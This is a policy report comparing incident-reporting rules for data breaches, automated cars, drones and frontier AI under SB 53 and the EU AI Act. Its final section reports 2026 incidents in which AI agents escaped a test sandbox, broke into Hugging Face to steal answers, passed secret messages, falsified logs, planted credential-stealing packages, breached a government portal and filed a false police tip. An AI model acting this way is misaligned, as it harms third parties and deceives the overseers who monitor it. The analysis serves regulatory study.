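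They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, with data up to 2006, found no significant effect, so the estimate depends somewhat on the period. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft. Many victims never complain, and a letter about a breach may prompt people to notice and report a theft they would have missed. If the letters do prompt more reports, the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

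The laws could work in two ways. People who get a letter can change a password or block new loans in their name, and companies that dread sending the letter may spend more on security. The study cannot separate the two effects. In a 2016 survey of about 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND, 62 per cent of those who had received a letter accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, which suggests that the letters lead to action. That is a much better response than privacy policies get, probably because the letter arrives after something has gone wrong and offers a specific thing to do.

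### Too many notices and too few

European authorities received an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey of the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. That is about 162,000 over the year, and 22 per cent more than the previous year's average of 363 a day.

Most reports concern minor incidents. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024, and about half concerned letters, emails or other messages sent to the wrong person. An authority can't investigate thousands of these, so it checks that the organisation has dealt with the problem, closes most of the files and keeps its investigators for serious cases. The small reports still have some value in bulk. If forty clinics report the same mistake with the same mailing software, the authority can warn other clinics.

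Part of the volume comes from companies that report when in doubt, because they risk a fine if they fail to report a serious breach but lose little by reporting a trivial one. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's data-protection regulator said that about a third of the organisations calling its breach line decided, after talking to its staff, that they did not need to report.

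Other organisations report too little. In the year to January 2025, DLA Piper counted 33,471 breach notifications in the Netherlands and 27,829 in Germany, or roughly 186 and 33 per 100,000 residents. Different reporting habits and different readings of the threshold are a more plausible explanation than Dutch organisations losing data almost six times as often. Some breaches that the Dutch would have reported must therefore go unreported in Germany.

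Late reports are easier to document. The security firm Redscan obtained British records of 182 breaches from the last year before the GDPR and found that companies took an average of 21 days to report a breach after discovering it. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline made such delays punishable. The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Criminals obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers in the breach, which took place in December 2018. The company learned of it on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February.

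Companies may be most tempted to hide serious attacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 per cent for the withheld ones. The paper concludes that managers withheld the more severe attacks, and estimates that they disclosed only when investors already saw about a 40 per cent chance that an attack had occurred. Investors may also have been punishing the secrecy, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were. The sample also omits attacks that nobody revealed.

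### Uber's concealed breach

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber, the ride-hailing company, that they had copied its data. They had information on 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driving-licence numbers. State laws required Uber to notify those drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating a 2014 breach at Uber, and the company's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the commission about Uber's security ten days before the hackers made contact.

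Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. This made the breach look like a harmless vulnerability report, which Uber would have had no duty to notify anyone about. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states.

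A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and rejected the argument that the agreements had retroactively authorised the intrusion as research.

Uber had the most to fear from reporting the new breach just when a report would have been most useful to the commission. The breach resembled the old one, so reporting it would have cast doubt on what the company was telling investigators about its improvements. A lower fine for late notices would hardly have changed Uber's incentive to stay quiet. The conviction gives security chiefs a strong personal reason not to mislead investigators, but it may also make some of them reluctant to write down what they know. Evidence at the trial indicated that Uber's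 chief executive at the time had known about the payment, but prosecutors did not charge him.

Companies can also fear reporting a flaw that has hurt nobody. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts on its social network Google+. Google saw no evidence of misuse and did not disclose the bug for months. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that an internal memo had warned of "immediate regulatory interest" if the bug became public.

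### The same facts on several forms

The electricity company in the example would have to describe one attack to at least four authorities within about ten days, while its engineers were still repairing the damage. Overlapping reporting duties are a long-standing complaint. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents across 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that an attack on a utility can fall under several of them, each with its own deadline and definition. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes another 72-hour reporting duty that is close to completion.

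Duplicate reporting also harms the authorities, because reports filed on different forms are hard to combine. Dixon and Frase warn that inconsistent data can become meaningless for statistics. A shared form would help with both problems.

The EU is debating how far to centralize incident reporting. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU website for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws, as part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. In October 2026 the member states rejected the single website. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want one entry point in each country, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that they also want an EU-level information point. A Belgian firm could then file once in Belgium,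 but a company with reporting duties in ten countries would benefit less. The European Parliament has not yet settled its position.

The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a notice to the authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. The electricity company would have an extra day to report, until Friday at 3 p.m. The higher threshold would matter more, since most misdirected letters would no longer have to be reported. It would also leave more to the company's own judgment, because the authority can't correct a company that underestimates a breach and doesn't report it. The member states also want longer deadlines and changes to the threshold, but DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that no duty has changed yet.

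CIRCIA instead lets a report to one federal agency count as a report to CISA, if the two agencies have agreed to share reports and ask for substantially similar information. It also created a council to harmonise federal rules. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). He spoke before the rule was published, so companies can't yet check his claim.

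Some laws limit how authorities may use a report, to make companies less afraid to report. German law forbids using a GDPR breach notice to fine the company that sent it unless the company agrees. Under NIS2, notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA will keep reports out of freedom-of-information releases and bar their use as evidence in enforcement actions.

These shields are limited. Frank Balonis, a security executive quoted by Poireault, points out that CIRCIA's protection "doesn't cover the underlying incident". An agency could still investigate the attack, find the same facts in the company's logs and act on them. Such a shield would not have reassured Uber, which was more worried about the facts of its breach than about the report itself. But if an authority could never act on what it learned, customers would have no remedy. Wei and Heim find that few systems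 are designed both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies responsible, because fear of fines discourages the candid reports needed for learning. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary.

### What AI laws can borrow

Staged reports suit AI well because on the first day a developer may know only that a model has done something dangerous, and finding the cause can take weeks. A short early warning alerts the authority without forcing the developer to guess the cause, and the final report can correct the first. The GDPR's duty on contractors is also worth copying. A deployer that sees harm could be required to alert the developer, who may be the only one able to find the cause.

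Reporting deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of an incident also carry over to AI, and the AI laws already set deadlines of their own. How well these work depends largely on what the company has to be aware of. If the deadline runs only from when managers conclude that a model has evaded control, they can delay reporting just as they can under Form 8-K, where the deadline runs from their own judgment. A deadline that runs from when staff see a model connect to an outside system without permission works more like the GDPR's.

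Breach laws have a clear test for what counts as an incident, which AI laws often lack. The owner of a database decides in advance who may open it, so engineers with good logs can usually agree on whether someone broke the rule and how many records they took. The test still works when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, because the victim has suffered an ordinary intrusion. It works much less well when a model gives a patient bad advice or falsifies a test result, because nobody has entered without permission and experts may disagree about whether the model malfunctioned. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident in mid-2025.

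Many breaches are also hard to miss because the attackers demand money or offer the data for sale. No attacker reveals that a model is misleading its users, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of a problem may never start unless the law also requires developers and deployers to look for problems.

An AI law would also do better to set a fixed date for the final report than to tie it to a remedy. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a remedy is available. A software maker can usually rewrite the faulty code and show that the old attack now fails. But a developer that trains a model to refuse one dangerous request often can't show that it will refuse the same request in other words. If the final report were due only after a complete remedy, it might never be due.

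## What has crash reporting for automated cars and drones shown?

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving cars that steer themselves, and the road-safety regulator has used the reports to open investigations of Tesla, Waymo and Avride. The reports do not show whose cars are safest, because most companies do not disclose how far their cars drive. Their accuracy also depends on the companies' honesty. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise did not mention in its report that its car had dragged a woman along the street. Drone pilots must also report accidents, but the authorities often have no other way to learn of them.

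### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The agency already had the power to demand reports from companies, so it needed no new law. The order applies only to the carmakers, software developers and fleet operators listed in it, of which there were 106 in May 2026. This order is the closest precedent for AI incident reporting because the reports concern software that acts in the world.

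The order has different rules for driver assistance and automated driving. Driver assistance (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving under set conditions, as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules.

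| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle had to be towed, with none of the above | No | Yes | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something | No | Yes | By the 15th of the next month |

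The reporting deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Managers therefore cannot delay a report by debating what happened, although they can under the American securities rule on cyber-attacks.

NHTSA has relaxed its reporting deadlines. In 2021 companies had one day to report any serious crash and ten days to update the report. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), in force from May 2023, gave companies five days if the crash had only set off an airbag or required a tow truck.

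The third amendment, in force since June 2025, abolished the one-day deadline. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a tow, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and let one company report a crash on behalf of all those involved. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA needs reports soon enough to preserve evidence, and five days is usually enough for that. Unlike a cyber-security agency, it does not have to warn the next victim.

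In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting forms for three more years, without changing the current rules. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### What NHTSA has learned from the reports

NHTSA's analysts counted 1,493 separate automated-driving crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 (Wiacek, 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*). All but 56 involved cars and other light vehicles. Crashes involving these vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, and there were 434 in the first half of 2025. By then, 89 per cent of the crashes involved a vehicle with no safety driver. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60 per cent of crashes with the system engaged, and the other vehicle ran into it in 97 per cent of rear-end crashes.

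NHTSA now expects about 3,700 initial crash reports a year for driver assistance and 5,400 for automated driving. The driver-assistance figure matches what it has been receiving, but the automated-driving figure is about six times the pace of early 2025. NHTSA either expects robotaxi fleets to grow very fast or has left a wide margin for error.

A few similar reports can be enough to start an investigation. In October 2024 NHTSA opened one after finding four reports of Teslas crashing in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, while using Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian. NHTSA had begun investigating Waymo in May 2024, partly because of reports that its robotaxis had hit gates, chains and parked cars. Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 vehicles a year later.

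The most recent example is Avride, which operates automated cars in Texas. NHTSA reviewed Avride's reports and footage of several crashes, and on 6 May 2026 it opened an investigation into how the software changes lanes and responds to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane (Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

The order does not cover dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In 2025 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA opened its investigation after seeing a news report, and Waymo recalled the software that December. NHTSA still declined in 2026 to require reports of near misses, saying they would increase the burden on companies.

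### Why the counts mislead

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. A company can therefore file more reports than its rival just because its cars drive more miles. The hypothetical fleets below show how misleading the raw count can be.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 120 | 30 |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 4 million |
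| Reports per million miles | 3 | 7.5 |
| Duplicate reports | 20 | 0 |
| Crashes the company never learned of | 0 | 10 |
| Actual crashes | 120 − 20 = 100 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2.5 | 10 |

Fleet A filed four times as many reports but crashed a quarter as often per mile. Dividing by mileage corrects most of the error, but not the part due to duplicates and unknown crashes. The comparison in the last row would still be unfair if Fleet A drove mainly on quiet suburban roads and Fleet B in city centres.

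The crashes that companies don't learn about mostly involve driver assistance. A robotaxi company constantly monitors its fleet, but a carmaker may not hear about a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that a company with good remote data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Tesla collects a lot of data from its cars but still has large gaps in its crash data. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device had fired, which happens in only about 18 per cent of crashes that police record. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had reported some crashes several months late.

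A report also does not mean that the automated car was to blame. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Las Vegas in July 2026. An SUV hit a Waymo car from behind as the Waymo slowed for a stop sign, and the SUV then struck a utility pole. Waymo had to report the crash because the people in the SUV went to hospital, and it appears in the data as a Waymo crash with serious injuries. Even a stationary car can contribute to a crash, for instance by stopping in a dangerous place, so an analyst has to read the description to judge who was at fault.

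Companies may black out parts of that description, as well as the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. In the Las Vegas report, the street names are blacked out. The description can reveal errors elsewhere on the form. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, identified five crashes in which a remote human operator had been driving a Tesla robotaxi. In two of the five reports, Tesla had not listed a remote operator in the driver field, and only the description showed that one had been driving.

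### Turning the reports into a crash rate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tried to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, shows how much filtering the crash reports need before they can be used for this. According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, which left 736.

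Most of the 736 crashes were too minor to compare with human crash statistics, which come from police reports. Robotaxi companies have to report even a scraped bumper, which a human driver often wouldn't report to anyone. Three researchers therefore read the description of every crash and judged that an ordinary driver would have called the police in only 22 per cent of them, according to Carrier Management (2026).

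The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, the one large operator that publishes its driverless mileage, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) explains. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. The comparison doesn't cover Waymo's competitors, and it depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people report. But the difference would disappear only if they had missed more than two-thirds of Waymo's comparable crashes.

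In its comments to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage from every fleet, broken down by location. NHTSA refused because it uses its crash-reporting order to spot defects early, not to rank companies, and it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That approach is reasonable for finding defects, since four similar crashes may reveal a fault whatever the mileage. But NHTSA also publishes the reports, and people inevitably use them to compare companies. Robotaxi operators already know their mileage, so reporting it every month would take little extra work.

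AI incident reports will need a denominator too, such as the number of conversations a model handles, and the developer has that figure.

### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

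The next day Cruise met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other authorities. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the whole event rather than describe it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the video in some meetings and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop.

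Cruise also filed its one-day report to NHTSA on 3 October and left the dragging out. Its ten-day update left it out again.

The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved after the first stop, and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled the software of 950 vehicles.

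In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. The NHTSA settlement also made Cruise report its fleet size and mileage, which the order did not require. In November, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December.

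The three payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it could no longer run driverless cars in California. An authority that can halt the use of an unsafe product can punish concealment much more effectively than one that can only impose fines of this size.

Regulators discovered the omission because they had other evidence: a video, a living victim, and the firefighters who had freed her from under the car. When an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the developer may have the only logs. A reporting law could reduce this problem by requiring the company to submit the original recording or logs with its report, so officials do not have to rely on a summary.

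Whistleblower protection could also help. Cruise was based in San Francisco, so California's general whistleblower law would have protected an employee who told NHTSA that the company's report was false.

### Carmakers and Consumer Reports in 2026

When NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order in 2026, carmakers wanted it to collect much less information. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026) argue that NHTSA underestimates the cost because it counts only the crashes that companies report, although companies must check every crash they hear about. Under older rules, they already handle about 18,000 injury and damage claims a year. Driver assistance was available in roughly half of new cars by the 2025 model year, so the number of crashes they must check will keep growing.

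The carmakers proposed ending reports on driver assistance and counting a crash only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, as international rules do. They also wanted to exclude minor damage and bar states from imposing their own reporting duties. They argued that a reporting requirement covering most new cars should be set by a formal regulation that the public can comment on.

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wanted NHTSA to keep the order and close its gaps. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, it objects that companies can hide crash descriptions and that they only have to report a crash if they receive notice of it. Ford, for example, collected data to improve its BlueCruise driver-assistance system, but had not designed the collection to detect crashes. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later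 from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports proposes requiring companies that can monitor their cars remotely to look for crashes.

NHTSA kept the order as it was. It estimates that complying takes all companies together 19,208 hours a year and costs about $2.4 million. The carmakers are right that this estimate leaves out some of the time spent checking claims. But if each of the 18,000 claims took an hour to check, the total would still be less than $5 million a year. That is a modest cost for reports that NHTSA says have informed numerous investigations of driver assistance.

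The older rules would be a poor substitute for those reports. Under them, companies report deaths and injuries only when somebody has alleged a defect, do not identify cars with driver assistance, and file only every quarter. A five-second limit would also leave out a crash in which the system handed control to a distracted driver eight seconds before impact. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to cover such handovers. IIHS suggests recording exactly which system was in control just before impact, which would be a better way to separate the cases.

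The carmakers' strongest argument is about procedure, and NHTSA's plan for a permanent regulation partly addresses it. The regulation could also adopt the proposal from Consumer Reports. Carmakers now benefit from collecting less data, because they then have fewer crashes to report.

### Drone accidents

The main US rule for commercial drones requires the pilot to tell the aviation regulator, the FAA, within ten days about any accident that seriously injured someone or knocked a person unconscious. The pilot must also report damage to property other than the drone if repairs would cost more than $500, or if the property was destroyed and was worth more than $500. The rule does not cover hobbyists.

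Many drone accidents probably go unreported, though nobody knows how many. The pilot may be the only person who knows who was flying, and a report can lead to an investigation of the pilot. Serap Gorucu and Yiannis Ampatzidis of the University of Florida estimated from hospital records that US emergency departments treated several thousand drone injuries between 2015 and 2020. Most of these were probably cuts and other minor injuries that pilots did not have to report, so the estimate is better evidence of how many injuries the rule doesn't cover than of how many pilots break it.

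Some drone pilots do not know they have had an accident. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near New York City. The helicopter landed safely with part of the drone stuck in it, and investigators used a serial number to trace the owner. He had been flying it far out of sight and did not know about the collision until they contacted him.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, such as deliveries. The rules would make the operating company, rather than an individual pilot, mainly responsible for the flights, and would require the company to keep flight records and report safety problems. A delivery company that tracks its drones remotely is much more likely than a hobbyist to notice a collision. It also knows how many hours its drones fly, so the FAA could calculate an accident rate if the agency collected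 those figures with the reports.

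## Which AI incidents must be reported, and were those of 2026 covered?

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the law's reporting triggers require a death or injury, and the attack caused neither. The EU AI Act's definition of a reportable incident is just as poorly suited to such an attack, but the European Commission interprets it broadly, and OpenAI did notify the Commission's AI Office. California's law probably didn't cover three smaller incidents that year either, and outsiders learned of them only weeks or months later. California's governor has since called for wider reporting, and the Commission reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic.

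### California's four triggers

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident:

- Weight theft: someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
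- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

Deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

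This is the only trigger that can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million, the developer might not have to report that either, because property damage counts as a catastrophe only above $1 billion.

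The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover every near miss. If a model had escaped and was about to disable a hospital's equipment, the 24-hour rule would apply only if the escape had already hurt someone or involved reportable deception.

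The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may send an update later but doesn't have to.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois kept most of California's definition of a reportable incident, which covers only rare events, but shortened the main deadline to 72 hours. According to KPMG, the definition in all three states includes catastrophes, deception, and theft of model weights that leads to injury. The contents of a New York report, as listed by the insurance publisher IRMI, match California's. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied to the incidents of 2026.

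The definition in the federal FRONTIER Act is still unsettled, because its sponsors have not yet published the text of the version they summarised in November.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. The event must directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
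- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough. The definition also includes some harms that California's leaves out, such as unlawful discrimination by a hiring system.

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems. The developer must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. But the duty will have no practical effect until December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

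Article 55, which already applies, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not specify a number of days, but the voluntary Code of Practice for these models does, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The regular updates are useful because a developer may never fully resolve a fault in a model.

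The Act's definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models poorly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act originally covered only AI systems built for a specific purpose. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but they did not adapt the definition.

| Law | What triggers a report | Is harm necessary? | Deadline |
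|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control | Yes: death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Yes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Deception of the developer | No, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Any of these, with an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | As above | 24 hours |
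| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Largely the same events as in California | Largely as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Yes, but not always injury | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, but not always injury | Without undue delay |
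| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | The same, plus serious cyber-security breaches | Not for a cyber-security breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cyber-security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

### Hugging Face and the words of SB 53

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' cyber-security skills. AI agents in the test gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, essentially to steal the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a board where agents left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

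On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The state could have reached that conclusion from the wording of the four triggers.

The attack falls outside two of the categories, loss of control and weight theft, because both require "death or bodily injury". OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody. This also rules out weight theft, regardless of what the agents copied.

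The attack was of a kind the law lists as a possible catastrophe, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but it was far too small to qualify.

Deception is the hardest category to decide. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving the people who monitor them. The statute exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the exemption probably did not cover the falsified logs. Mission Local describes the law more narrowly, as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude anything that began in a test.

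The answer then depends on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers posed no threat to 50 lives. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents able to break into a company and hide their tracks make a disastrous cyberattack more likely. According to LawAI, a developer cannot make this judgment with confidence. The developer also has to make it before anyone else knows the facts, and has little reason to decide against itself.

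LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was above SB 53's computing threshold, so it is also unclear whether the law covered that model. As training methods improve, developers will probably be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would very likely have covered the attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, shows that loss of control was then reportable if it damaged "rights in money or property". Theft of model weights was reportable without any injury. Deception was reportable without evidence that it increased catastrophic risk, so the falsified logs alone would probably have made the attack reportable.

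The legislature narrowed the bill that September to satisfy its opponents. According to the committee's analysis from that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack. This is uncertain because SB 1047 also made reporting depend on whether an incident had increased the risk of a much larger harm.

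Even if SB 53 had required a report of the attack, California would have received only four short items of information. The public received a detailed account from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that investigated with OpenAI's permission and published their findings in late August. But OpenAI set the limits of that investigation. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

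### Why the EU received a report

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, although the Act's definition did not clearly require it. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. Serious harm to property would also count, but LawAI explains that "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but property damage below $1 billion does not trigger its reporting duty.

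The Commission has tried to fill this gap through interpretation. Its guidelines for general-purpose models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. This evidently includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because one of the Commission's examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice is more explicit, requiring signatories to report a serious breach if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it.

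Neither document binds the courts. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, has more room to dispute the Commission's reading. Signatories can still argue over how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". LawAI points to several features that made this breach serious, including the number of agents and how they got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and each other.

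The Act also has a gap for internal models, because it mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report. California's law is better on this point because it covers internal models above the computing threshold.

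### Three smaller incidents

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about the incident, even though the Commission's guidelines give cyberattacks as an example of what to report.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

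In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, so it probably misled nobody. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", October 2026).

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU Act's definition as written? | Reportable on the Commission's broader reading? | Delay before the affected party, an authority or the public knew |
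|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, June to July | No, according to the state | Probably not | Yes, and OpenAI reported it | About three weeks at most from the break-in, which came after 9 July |
| RubyGems, May | Probably not: no known injury | Probably not | Arguably, but OpenAI did not report it | More than a month: it came to light after the Hugging Face attack |
| Medicare portal, June | Probably not: no known injury | Probably not | Arguably; OpenAI has not said whether it reported it | About three months |
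| Philadelphia police tip, July | No: no injury | Probably not | Probably not: no cyber-security breach | About two months |

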